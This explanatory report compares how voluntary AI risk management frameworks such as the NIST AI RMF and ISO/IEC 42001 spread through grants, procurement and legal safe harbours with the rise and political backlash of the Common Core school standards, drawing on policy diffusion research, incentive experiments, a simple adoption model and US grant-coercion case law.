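# Voluntary AI standards spread by incentives and the risk of political backlash

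## Voluntary standards, incentives and the Common Core comparison

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires anyone to follow, such as the reading skills a school should teach nine-year-olds or the way a company should test its software. Governments often spread these standards by rewarding those who adopt them. The Common Core, a set of school standards in English and mathematics, spread this way across most of the United States after 2009, and within about four years it faced an organised revolt. Governments now use similar means to promote AI risk management frameworks, which are voluntary standards for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI. Whether these frameworks face the same revolt depends in part on how they spread.

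### Five routes to adoption

| Route | Who pays | Who decides | What refusal costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | The adopter | The adopter | Nothing directly, perhaps some reputation |
| Purchasing | The supplier at first, then the government if the price rises | The agency sets the term; the supplier decides whether to sell | The contract |
| Grants | The government that gives the money, though it may not cover the full cost | The funder sets the condition; the recipient decides whether to apply | The grant |
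| Legal protection | The adopter, and anyone whose case against the adopter then fails | The legislature names the standard; the adopter decides whether to follow it | A weaker position in court |
| Mandate | Whoever the law covers | The legislature or regulator | A penalty |

Most voluntary standards start with persuasion. Someone publishes a document, and those who find it useful bear the cost of using it. A government can also promote a standard through a procurement condition, a term that suppliers must accept to sell to it. A supplier with mostly private customers can give up the sale, but one that depends on public contracts has little choice.

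A grant condition is a term that a state or organisation must meet to receive public money. Grants and contracts can create incentive-dependent adopters, meaning states or firms that adopt a standard only for the reward. They look the same from outside as adopters who believe in the standard, at least until the reward stops.

Legal protection costs the treasury very little. It is usually a safe harbour, such as a defence in court for those who follow a named standard. *Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a 2025 Texas statute of this kind. It gives companies that comply with a recognised AI risk management framework an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the accusation is otherwise sound.

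A mandate is a legal duty to follow a standard, with a penalty for failing to. Statutes can combine mandates with voluntary approaches. Colorado's AI Act originally required organisations using AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework, and also gave them a legal defence for doing so. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. California lets developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, decline to follow national and international standards, but they must publish whether and how far they follow them.

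Refusing a voluntary standard can carry legal risk even where no statute mentions it, because American courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. Fryc concludes that the AI frameworks are turning into "de facto legal requirements". That may prove right, but the court decisions behind the argument involve a school district, a cruise line, car makers and a tyre company, so the conclusion is still a forecast of how judges will treat an AI framework.

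### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The framework that both Texas and Colorado named comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the AI programme of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory led the work and released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023. While developing it, NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

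NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers organisation-wide policies, training and responsibilities. Map establishes what a particular AI system is for and whom it could affect. Measure tests the system, and Manage turns the results into decisions. The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe in a single sentence an outcome the organisation should achieve. Users may choose which ones to apply, and NIST warns that they are not a checklist.

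Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. It might work through the functions like this:

- **Govern.** An executive takes responsibility for the decision to use the model (subcategory 2.3). Because an outside company built it, the hospital also plans for what staff will do when the vendor's system fails (category 6).
- **Map.** The hospital writes down the model's purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the harm a wrong ranking could do (1.1). It also defines how a nurse oversees the ranking and when the nurse can overrule it (3.5).
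- **Measure.** Staff test the model on the hospital's own past patients, since the framework asks for evidence from conditions similar to real use (2.3). They compare errors between groups of patients (2.11). Say the model ranks 4% of critically ill patients too low, but 9% of those who speak little English.
- **Manage.** The hospital decides whether to go ahead (1.1). If it does, it gives someone the authority and the means to switch the model off (2.4), and it sets up monitoring that collects nurses' reports and deals with incidents (4.1).

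NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the hospital must decide for itself, within the law, whether 9% is too many. Two hospitals could follow every step above with the same numbers, reach opposite decisions about buying the model, and both truthfully claim to have used the framework. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also makes adoption hard for an outsider to verify, which is awkward for a government that wants to reward it. The 2023 text also offered no proof that the method works, and NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work.

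ISO/IEC 42001 helps solve the verification problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. ISO (2023) describes it as a set of requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation plans and applies controls, checks the results, corrects any problems and repeats the cycle.

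The main practical difference from the NIST framework is the certificate. According to DQS, a company that sells these audits, an accredited outside body audits the organisation in two stages, issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements, and returns periodically to check that it still does. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the auditors. iTeh's summary lists rules on audit time and on suspending or withdrawing certificates. A purchasing officer can ask for a certificate without having to judge a supplier's risk management.

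The certificate covers less than a buyer might assume, because ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation and does not examine the details of single applications. An auditor at the hospital would look for a sound procedure for approving and monitoring AI systems. The auditor would consider the 9% figure mainly to see whether that procedure had caught it.

### Common Core as a warning, and where the comparison fails

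Groups representing the nation's governors and state education chiefs developed the Common Core, released in 2010, to prepare high school graduates for college or work. Education Week (2017) counted 45 states and the District of Columbia as adopters at the peak. The US Department of Education had given states financial incentives to adopt the standards. These incentives appeared to work well at first, bringing in nearly every state quickly, but the federal involvement then gave opponents something to campaign against. The standards became a political liability, while teachers searched for matching curricula and worried about new tests. Many states went on to revise, rename or replace the standards. The case's value as a warning for AI depends largely on how much of the anger came from the incentives and how much from the tests, which is harder to determine.

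The Common Core differs greatly from AI frameworks because it was written for state governments to adopt as rules for public schools, while the frameworks are mostly meant for companies. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, classifies the NIST framework as applying primarily to the private sector. A state adopts a school standard through a public decision that a later legislature can reverse and that voters can hold against whoever made it. A company that adopts the NIST framework changes its internal procedures and can stop if it loses interest. Parents saw the Common Core in their children's homework, but patients at a hospital that followed an AI framework would probably never learn that it had affected the order in which a doctor saw them.

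Americans have also long argued over local control of schools, whereas a software company has no comparable claim to govern itself. The Conversation quoted a tweet in which Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said he wanted to get rid of the Common Core to "keep education local".

The difference from Common Core is smaller than it first looks, because state legislatures become involved whenever a state law names an AI framework. They can repeal such a law, much as Oklahoma repealed Common Core in 2014. Some users of AI frameworks are also public bodies. A backlash like the one Common Core faced is therefore easiest to imagine against the laws and grants that reward a framework. Companies that dislike the framework itself can respond more quietly, such as by lobbying or ignoring it.

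### What counts as backlash, and what counts as survival

Backlash means organised opposition that tries to repeal, weaken or rename a standard after its adoption. Political scientists define the term in different ways. *Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025), a study of climate policy, treats backlash as "an abrupt negative reaction to policy action" that can threaten a policy's adoption as well as its durability. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Alter and Zürn, 2020) sets three conditions: the movement wants to return to an earlier state of affairs, its goals and tactics break with normal politics, and it has entered mainstream public debate.

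The choice of definition affects what counts as backlash. Parents who fill a statehouse to demand the old mathematics back could satisfy all three of Alter and Zürn's conditions. An industry group that quietly persuades an agency to weaken a framework might satisfy none, yet it would still be organised opposition to a standard, and a likely form of opposition to AI standards. However, the broader definition can also include ordinary politics. Education Week notes that most states revise their school standards every seven to ten years anyway, so a revision is poor evidence of backlash unless an opponent wanted it.

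A standard's legal status, name and content in use can change independently, so its durability has to be judged separately for each. *Common Core Revisions* (Sparks, 2017) reported a count by the research firm Abt Associates, which found that, of 46 adopters, eight had repealed or withdrawn the standards by January 2017, 21 had made changes and 17 had left them as they were. These figures could be read as 29 adopters turning away from the Common Core or as 38 keeping some version of it. Most of the changes were not substantial. Illinois kept the wording and changed the name, according to Education Week's *Despite Controversy, Most States Continue to Use Common Core* (2017). In its replacement, the "Next Generation Learning Standards", New York dropped some standards and made small wording changes to others, District Administration reported.

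Achieve (2017), a nonprofit that works on state standards, reviewed the revised standards of 24 states and found that most had kept them rigorous. In English, 20 of the 24 still had every feature the reviewers looked for. The mathematics standards had more gaps, with 12 states not emphasising mathematical modelling in high school and six lacking statistics topics. Achieve had helped lead the push for the Common Core, so it had an interest in a favourable finding. Because its criteria came mostly from the Common Core, the review can show what states kept but is poor evidence of whether they should have kept it. The reviewers also did not visit classrooms, so their finding reveals little about what teachers taught.

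A standard's name goes before its content because opponents campaign against the name and a legislature can remove it quickly. Replacing the content requires new textbooks, new tests, retrained teachers and someone to write better standards. Mathematics experts had criticised the older state standards as overstuffed and incoherent, which made going back to them unattractive.

AI was also renamed recently, though not because of a revolt. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, so the legal content did not change. NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the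 AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Content can also change while a name stays the same. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

### Evidence that bears on the comparison

Theories of political behaviour can explain why a reward might cause resentment, but not how often it does. The history of the Common Core shows who opposed the standards and the order of events, but with only one case it is hard to separate the effect of federal money from the effects of the tests and the partisan politics of the same years. Statistical studies compare states to try to separate these effects, which is difficult because there are only fifty states and nearly all of them adopted the standards.

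Surveys can isolate the effect of a standard's name. If researchers describe the same standard to two random groups and name it to only one, any difference in support comes from the name. However, survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people will organise against. People also remember the Common Core because it provoked a backlash, so it may not be typical. Other standards that governments promoted with rewards, in cybersecurity, building, health records and science teaching, show whether such a backlash is usual or rare.

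The record of AI frameworks themselves is the most direct evidence, but it is also the shortest. As of December 2026, the NIST framework is almost four years old, about as old as the Common Core was when it faced a revolt. Some of the rewards for following the NIST framework, including the Texas defence, are newer still, so a lack of backlash so far is less reassuring than the framework's age suggests.

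## Theories of why paying for adoption could provoke a backlash

### Why governments copy one another

A state's reason for adopting a standard affects how easily it will give the standard up. Political scientists study these reasons as part of policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested four of these reasons by tracking three kinds of antismoking law across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

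A government that learns looks at whether a policy worked elsewhere. One facing economic competition considers how its neighbours' choices will affect local business, so a city may hold back from a smoking ban in case diners drive to the next town. A government that imitates copies another it would like to resemble, whatever the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Coercion is pressure from outside, usually from a higher level of government. They count money as one form of it, citing the threat of lost highway funds, which pushed states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages.

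Shipan and Volden found signs of all four mechanisms. The odds that a city would adopt a restriction rose by 49% for every additional ten percentage points of its state's population already living under a local version of it. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbour had done so, though this estimate shrank by more than half once they allowed for the other mechanisms. The effect of a larger neighbour also fell by nearly half within two years, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

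Cities rarely repealed their laws, so the fading of imitation does not mean that the imitators dropped theirs. The study tested coercion through state laws that covered the same ground as local ones or barred them, not through money. State laws that barred local ones cut the odds of local adoption by 94%. It therefore remains unclear what happens to paid adopters after the money stops, although Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can also study the abandonment of policies as diffusion.

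The distinction between learning and coercion helps explain why paid adoption might not last. Governments can't learn from a policy that no one has tried, so a reward offered soon after a standard appears will mostly attract governments that have no evidence it works. Their commitment is likely to be shallow, which might explain why they gradually abandon the standard. But a backlash also requires people who actively oppose it.

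### Why opponents organise

Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, treats backlash as an extreme case of negative policy feedback. Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on politics once it is in force. It is negative when people organise against the policy and weaken its supporters. Opponents may expect to lose money or believe that the policy shows too little respect for their values or their standing in society.

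SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's 2023 book *Countermobilization*, explains that opponents need a grievance, means such as money and members, and opportunities to use them. The American political system offers many, because a group that fails in Congress can try a statehouse, a governor or a court. The book also covers changes that set off no backlash, including the government's bailout of savings and loan associations.

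On this theory, the losses come from what the standard requires, such as new tests or more paperwork. The grant itself is not an obvious source of anger, because it takes nothing from the state that receives it. But it spreads those requirements to places that would never have volunteered for them, and it involves the federal government in matters that people may regard as local. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, names the growth of federal activity as one of three reasons backlash has spread, along with party polarisation and unsettling cultural change.

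Patashnik's evidence for the spread of backlash is a set of 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic issues that mentioned the word between 1960 and 2019. The count was highest in 1964, at 171, but three of the top five years were 2016, 2017 and 2019. Most of the articles from the 1960s were about civil rights, while those from the 2010s also covered subjects such as health care, trade and immigration. He presents the count as a rough indicator, which seems right, since the word itself may simply have become more popular with journalists.

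SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash covers ordinary politics, such as patients complaining about the cost of their health insurance, and suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. That would exclude a software supplier fighting a costly procurement condition, because the supplier has lost money but no social standing.

### When a reward weakens goodwill

Economists usually assume that a reward adds to whatever willingness people already had. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found that it often takes some of that willingness away, an effect called crowding out. In their model, a person decides how much to contribute to a shared project. With a subsidy of *s* per unit, the reward for contributing one more unit is:

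φ + s + λ₀(1 + λc + λm·s)

Here φ is the person's own share of the extra benefit, and λ₀ is the strength of their values before anyone pays them. λc is the change in those values from the mere presence of payment, and λm is the further change with each extra unit of payment. If λc and λm are both zero, the subsidy adds exactly *s*. If λc is negative and the subsidy is small, people may contribute less than they would have without it.

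In one of the experiments, Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a group project. Without a bonus, purely selfish players would have given 25 units, but the students gave 37 on average. With a large bonus for the top contributor, selfish players would have given 50, and the students gave 53. The bonus therefore raised contributions by 16 units, rather than the 25 expected from self-interest alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus alone reduced the students' original generosity by 21%, and that each extra unit of bonus was 26% less effective than expected.

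The damage from an incentive can continue after the incentive is removed. When six day care centres in Haifa began fining parents who arrived late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Lateness did not change at four centres that never charged a fine.

Control aversion, a dislike of having one's choices restricted, is the mechanism that most closely fits a grant condition. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, Swiss students playing employers could either set a minimum level of production or leave the choice to their workers. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum, and most took it as a sign of distrust. Employers who set the lowest minimum earned half as much as those who set none. Schnedler and Vadovic later found that workers did not react this way to controls they had imposed themselves. States might likewise accept a condition more readily if they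 had written the standard. The Common Core is hard to classify because groups representing state leaders wrote it, but the federal government tied money to it.

Rewards and penalties can also strengthen goodwill, as they did in 31% of the studies. In 2002, Ireland's small tax on plastic bags cut their use by 94% in two weeks, and it seems to have worked partly by making waste look antisocial.

All this evidence comes from individuals, mostly in situations where generosity mattered. A company that adopts an AI framework to win a contract may have had no goodwill to lose. Participants who resented an incentive also contributed less but did not organise against it. Crowding out is therefore a better explanation for half-hearted compliance than for political backlash.

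### An illustrative model of adoption and exit

A simple model with invented numbers shows how payment, exit costs and political attacks interact. In the model, the net benefits of adopting a standard are spread evenly from −30 to +20 across 50 states. Without payment, the 20 states with positive net benefits adopt it. If each state expects a grant worth 25, the 45 states with net benefits above −25 adopt it, including 25 incentive-dependent adopters that would not adopt without the grant.

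Suppose the money then ends. If leaving were free, all 25 incentive-dependent states would leave. But replacing a standard is expensive. If leaving costs 20, only the 5 states that lose more than 20 by staying will leave, and the other 20 will keep a standard they would not have chosen. If a political attack then lowers every adopter's benefit by 10, a total of 15 will leave, all of them incentive-dependent.

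The number of states that leave equals the grant plus the attack minus the exit cost, as long as the result is between zero and the number of adopters. The table shows results for different values of all three.

| Grant | Exit cost | Attack | States that adopt | States that leave | States that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
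| 25 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

Under the same attack, and with an exit cost of 20, grants of 10 and 25 both leave 30 states with the standard. The larger grant only adds 15 adopters who later leave, which looks like a revolt. But it still leaves ten more states with the standard than no grant would have, so the number of repeals is a poor guide to whether payment failed.

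Payment backfires only if it causes the attack and the attack outweighs the cost of leaving. With an exit cost of 20, an attack of 10 leaves 30 states with the standard, compared with the 20 that would have adopted it without payment and faced no attack. With an exit cost of 5, the same attack leaves 15, so the government would have done better to pay nothing. The risk of payment therefore depends largely on the size of the attack it causes and the exit cost, but most accounts of the Common Core concentrate on the anger and give little attention to exit costs.

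The model can treat crowding out as a loss that comes with the payment. If any payment lowers every state's benefit by 5, a grant of 3 attracts only 18 states, two fewer than would adopt without one. The model can also allow for renaming: if the attack targets the standard's name and a state can escape it by spending 5 on a new name, only 10 states leave, and the other 35 rename the standard and keep using it.

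The model leaves out some important things. It assumes that states ignore the future cost of leaving when they sign up, which is plausible if the governor who takes the grant expects to be out of office by then. It also assumes that states decide separately, but in practice the first state to repeal a standard may show others how to do it, which would lower their exit costs. If exit costs fell from 20 to 15, five more states would leave.

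### When US courts treat a grant condition as coercion

Critics of a standard that states are paid to adopt often say the states had no real choice. American courts have a test for whether a state had a choice, because Congress may attach conditions to grants but may not order states to run federal programmes.

In 1984 Congress directed the secretary of transportation to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, abridged in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, sets out the limits on such conditions. A condition on federal funding must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state it unambiguously. It should also relate to the purpose of the federal programme, and no other part of the Constitution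 may forbid it. Even a condition that meets these requirements can be unconstitutional if the financial pressure amounts to compulsion.

South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of certain highway grants, which Rehnquist called "relatively mild encouragement". The state argued that the law's success in getting other states to comply proved it was coercive. The Court disagreed, and the model shows why that is reasonable, since 45 of 50 states can accept an offer that each is free to refuse.

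In 2012, the Supreme Court became the first court to find a grant condition on a state coercive. The case, NFIB v. Sebelius, was a challenge by states and others to the 2010 health care law. The law required states to expand Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money, including what they already received. Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* puts this money at 10% of an average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" (reprinted in UNC School of Government's *Case Discussion Example*). The Court kept the expansion but ruled that states could refuse it and lose only the money for the expansion.

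Roberts did not say how much less than 10% would be acceptable, and few federal programmes come close to Medicaid's size. He objected mainly to threatening existing funds to make states join what he regarded as a new programme. Offering new money is much safer, and Race to the Top did this through a federal competition that rewarded states for adopting standards like the Common Core. A threat can also be too small to be coercive. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) doubts that a plan to deny broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws is coercive, though he finds other legal faults with it.

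A lawful condition can still cause resentment. Shipan and Volden class the highway threat as coercion even though the Court called it mild, and voters may agree with them. In the model, offering a state 25 and threatening to take 25 away have the same effect on adoption, but people respond to them differently. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which workers reduced their effort more when employers presented an incentive as a deduction from pay than as a bonus.

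### Why payment might protect a standard

Much of the research on policy feedback supports the opposite conclusion, that policies create their own defenders. Patashnik cites work on Social Security and the GI Bill, which gave benefits to returning soldiers, and notes that conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after it passed. Funding for a standard could have a similar effect, because it pays for training and software and creates business for publishers, auditors and consultants, who then have a reason to defend the standard.

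A state that drops a standard has to pay again to replace what its earlier spending bought, so that spending can raise the cost of leaving, even though sunk costs (money already spent) are not in themselves a reason to stay. Experience may also make the standard more useful. In the model, if use had raised every adopter's benefit by 10 before the attack, only 5 states would have left instead of 15. An early attack is therefore the most dangerous, and supporters gain from any delay to it. Patashnik similarly suggests that reformers make a programme more redistributive only after it is established.

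But a standard is unlikely to win defenders as loyal as Social Security's. Retired people can see their payments, while few pupils or patients would notice that a standard had helped them. Patashnik considers policies that serve such scattered groups especially vulnerable. The active defenders would mostly be auditors, publishers and organisations that have already paid to comply. Some companies might want the standard made compulsory so that their competitors have to pay too.

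Patashnik also argues that research on loyal constituencies reflects a calmer period, before the ten-year fight over the 2010 health care law, but he accepts that existing programmes remain hard to dismantle. Paying for adoption may therefore increase opposition to a standard while also making the standard more likely to survive it.

### Predictions to test

- If shallow commitment is the main problem, incentive-dependent adopters will leave first. Crowding out would instead reduce enthusiasm most among the standard's early believers, because they had the most goodwill to lose.
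- Where leaving is cheap, adopters will leave soon after the reward ends. Where it is expensive, they will stay until a political attack. Companies that follow an AI framework should therefore leave earlier than states with new school standards.
- On Patashnik's theory, opposition will come from organised groups that lose money or status, and it will begin when the requirements reach them, perhaps years after the grant. Unpaid standards with the same burdens should then meet similar opposition. If only the paid ones do, the payment itself is probably to blame.
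- If abandonment spreads as adoption does, each repeal will make repeal more likely in similar or neighbouring states.
- A standard that adopters have used for longer before an attack will lose fewer of them, and its content will outlast its name wherever renaming is cheap.

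## The case history of Common Core, from 2009 to today

### How state leaders wrote the standards

Before the Common Core, in the early 1990s, the federal government had paid teachers and scholars to write voluntary national school standards in subjects from history to the arts. Lynne Cheney of the National Endowment for the Humanities attacked the history standards in 1994, before their release, and the Senate condemned them almost unanimously a year later, as Jochim and Lavery recount in *The evolving politics of the Common Core* (2015). The organisers of the Common Core wanted to avoid a repeat. They left out history and science and took no federal money to write the standards, according to Elkind's *How Business Got Schooled in the War Over Common Core* (2015).

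State education chiefs first discussed a single set of standards in November 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Common Core State Standards and Assessments*. In April 2009 their association, the Council of Chief State School Officers, began organising the work with the National Governors Association, and 48 states had joined by September. The standards' writers asked what colleges and employers expected of high school graduates, then worked backwards to each earlier grade. Nearly 10,000 people commented on the draft of March 2010, and the final version appeared on 2 June. To count as an adopter, a state had to take every standard word for word, though it could add standards of its own, up to a limit of 15%.

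Governors signed an agreement that accepted an "appropriate federal role in supporting this state-led effort", including incentives. Joanne Weiss, then a senior official at the US Department of Education, told Elkind that the department had discussed whether to stay out because of a possible political backlash.

Much of the money came from Bill Gates. In the summer of 2008 Gene Wilhoit, the director of the school chiefs' association, and David Coleman, later a lead author of the standards, asked Bill and Melinda Gates to pay for the project. Lyndsey Layton's 2014 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by Portside as *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*, found that the Gates Foundation had spent more than $200 million on developing and promoting the standards. The foundation gave money to both national teachers' unions, business groups, and think tanks on the left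 and right. It gave $959,116 in one grant to the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, which appraised the standards and found them "clearly superior" to those of most states.

Sarah Reckhow, who studies philanthropy at Michigan State University, told Layton that foundations usually pay for a small trial, let outsiders evaluate it, and only then promote the idea. The Gates Foundation paid for the standards and their promotion at the same time. This won over organisations quickly but did little to persuade the people who would have to live with the standards. Education Next's *The Politics of the Common Core Assessments* argues that most of the campaign's prominent supporters had no personal stake in what happened in schools, so their support was likely to weaken under pressure.

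### Race to the Top's money, points and deadline

The economic stimulus law of February 2009 provided $4.35 billion for Race to the Top, the largest competitive education grant programme in American history. About $4 billion went to states and $350 million to new tests. Reviewers scored each state's application out of 500. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009), the largest block, 138 points, concerned teachers and school leaders. Of those points, 58 were for plans to evaluate them partly by their students' progress. Standards and tests were worth 70 points, or 14% of the total. The department's *Appendix B. Scoring Rubric* sets out how a state could earn them.

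| Criterion | Points | What reviewers looked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing common standards | 20 | Membership of a group of states writing them, with high marks for size only if the group included most states |
| Adopting common standards | 20 | Adoption by 2 August 2010 for high marks, or later in 2010 for low marks |
| Developing common tests | 10 | Membership of a group writing them, with the same rule about size |
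| Moving to the new standards and tests | 20 | A good plan for training, teaching materials and the rest of the change |

The deadline mattered most to states that applied in the second round, because they had to adopt the standards by then, not just promise to. A state that met the deadline could expect 15 to 20 of the 20 points for adoption. One with a good plan to adopt later in the year could expect 5 at most, and one that planned to adopt in 2011 would get none. A state that missed the deadline therefore lost at least 10 points, or 2% of the total, and at most 20.

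The U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Fund* (2009), which contains the final rules, explains that the department first proposed a deadline of June 2010 but moved it to August after commenters objected that states needed time for local review and legislation. August was the latest date that would still let the department commit all the money by 30 September, as the law required. The standards came out on 2 June, so states had two months to read and adopt the finished text. Layton notes that the process can typically take five years.

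States were also short of money. Terry Holliday, Kentucky's education commissioner, said the state could not have paid to write new standards itself. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Layton that states "saw a chance to have a crack at a couple of million bucks". States could win much more than that, between $20 million and $700 million, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards (inc. Race to the Top) (2009)*. The Gates Foundation gave $2.7 million to help 24 states write their applications, which averaged 300 pages.

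Kentucky adopted the standards in February 2010, before they were finished. West Virginia and Wisconsin adopted them on the day they came out, and California and Colorado on the day of the deadline. By then 30 states and the District of Columbia had adopted them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jochim and Lavery count 39 states by August, but the service's list of adoption dates does not reach 39 until the end of the year. Six more states followed in 2011 and 2012.

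Few people noticed when states adopted Common Core. In most states an education board approved the standards at a public meeting, and Tony Bennett, then Indiana's elected schools superintendent, recalled no criticism. Legislatures took part in only seven states. Jochim and Lavery argue that using boards only postponed the fight, and their data weakly support this. By September 2014, three of the seven states whose legislatures had taken part had seen no bill hostile to the standards, compared with four of the other 38 full adopters. But seven states is a small sample, and one of them, Oklahoma, repealed the standards.

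### Federal tests and waivers

In September 2010 the Department of Education gave grants to two consortia of states to write tests that matched the standards. The Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) eventually received $185.9 million and Smarter Balanced $175.8 million. Each consortium needed at least 15 states, and every member had to promise to adopt common standards by the end of 2011. The organisers had avoided using federal money to write the standards, but it paid directly for the tests.

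The next incentive was relief from an existing law. No Child Left Behind, signed in 2002, required every student to be proficient in English and mathematics by 2014, and schools that fell behind faced penalties. The target was unattainable, and Congress had failed to revise the law on schedule in 2007. In September 2011 the administration offered to waive many of the law's requirements for states that met certain conditions. A state needed standards that prepared students for college and work. It could either use standards common to "a significant number of States" or have its public universities certify its own. It also had to evaluate teachers partly by their students' progress on tests.

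More than 40 states had adopted the Common Core before the waiver offer, so the waivers can't explain most adoptions. Of the two states that adopted it in full afterwards, Montana never applied for a waiver. But 43 states held waivers by July 2014, and a state that dropped the standards could lose its waiver. In terms of the earlier model, the waivers made it harder to leave after Race to the Top had increased the reward for joining.

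They also meant that many states had to introduce new standards, new tests and new teacher evaluations within two or three years, and the evaluations depended on the tests. States that got their waivers early had to have the new evaluations running by the 2014–15 school year, when most states were also switching to new tests.

### Who objected, and when

Conservatives were the first to organise against the standards. Gayle Ruzicka, who led the Utah branch of the conservative Eagle Forum, began to hear about the Common Core in late 2010 and saw it as "a backdoor way in to national standards". She named it "Obamacore". In Indiana in 2011, Heather Crossin founded Hoosiers Against Common Core and sought out local branches of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against big government. The American Principles Project, a national organisation, set up the group's website and flew people in for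 rallies. Tony Bennett, Indiana's schools superintendent, lost his post in November 2012 to a Democrat who had voiced doubts about the standards, though he had also championed school vouchers and tough teacher evaluations. In April 2013 the Republican National Committee condemned the standards as an "inappropriate overreach".

Jochim and Lavery tracked the spread of the opposition through state legislatures. Between 2011 and September 2014, legislators introduced 785 bills about the Common Core, of which 238 were hostile. The number of hostile bills rose eightfold between 2012 and 2014. The hostile count somewhat overstates the opposition, because it includes any bill to review or slow down the standards. In 2011 the bills were mainly about local control and the legislature's right to oversee the standards. None mentioned testing, student privacy or the use of results to hold schools and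 teachers accountable, but by 2014 all three had become prominent.

Both national teachers' unions had endorsed the standards and continued to support them, but they objected to the speed of the change and to the use of the new test scores in teacher evaluations. Dennis Van Roekel, the president of the larger union, the National Education Association, called the introduction of the standards "completely botched". Associations of principals and school administrators also backed the standards and asked for more time. In 2013 the federal government let states apply for an extra year before evaluations affected teachers' jobs, and it made a further concession in August 2014. By then, Jochim and Lavery say, teachers' support had fallen considerably. They argue that the government could have avoided much of this loss by waiting longer before using the scores.

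The teachers' grievance also drew Democrats into the opposition. On average, Republicans made up 92% of the sponsors of bills against Common Core that focused on local control, but only 61% for those that focused on accountability.

Parents objected to the length and difficulty of the tests, to the collection of data about their children, and to homework they could not help with. Crossin became involved because her eight-year-old daughter had to explain her reasoning for three times nine as well as give the answer. Many parents first heard of the standards through such homework, after states had adopted them. Their anger grew as the new tests approached and as news of National Security Agency surveillance made a federal database of children's scores seem plausible, although no one was building one.

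Scholars disagreed about the standards' content and about whether standards matter. Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution said there was no correlation between the quality of a state's standards and its students' achievement, so even excellent standards might change little. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education at New York University, thought national standardisation would benefit companies that sell to schools. Other critics thought the English standards favoured factual texts too heavily over literature, and people complained both that the standards were too hard and that they were too easy. These arguments seem to have had little direct effect on legislation. Jochim and Lavery's list of eight issues, drawn from a sample of the bills, does not include the quality of the standards.

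### Repeals, exits and the federal ban

Three states repealed the standards in 2014, and each did it differently.

- **Indiana** passed a law that required its education board to adopt new standards before 1 July. Analysts found the new ones similar or identical to the Common Core in many areas, and the state kept its waiver.
- **South Carolina** repealed the standards on 30 May but used them for one more school year, as WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014) reported. State officials said they had no time for a complete rewrite. They expected to keep much of the text and add requirements such as memorising multiplication tables. South Carolina kept its waiver too.
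- **Oklahoma** dropped the standards the following week with immediate effect, under a governor who had once supported them. It had no approved replacement, so the Department of Education refused to extend its waiver. The department restored it that November, after the state's public universities had certified the older standards that schools had gone back to.

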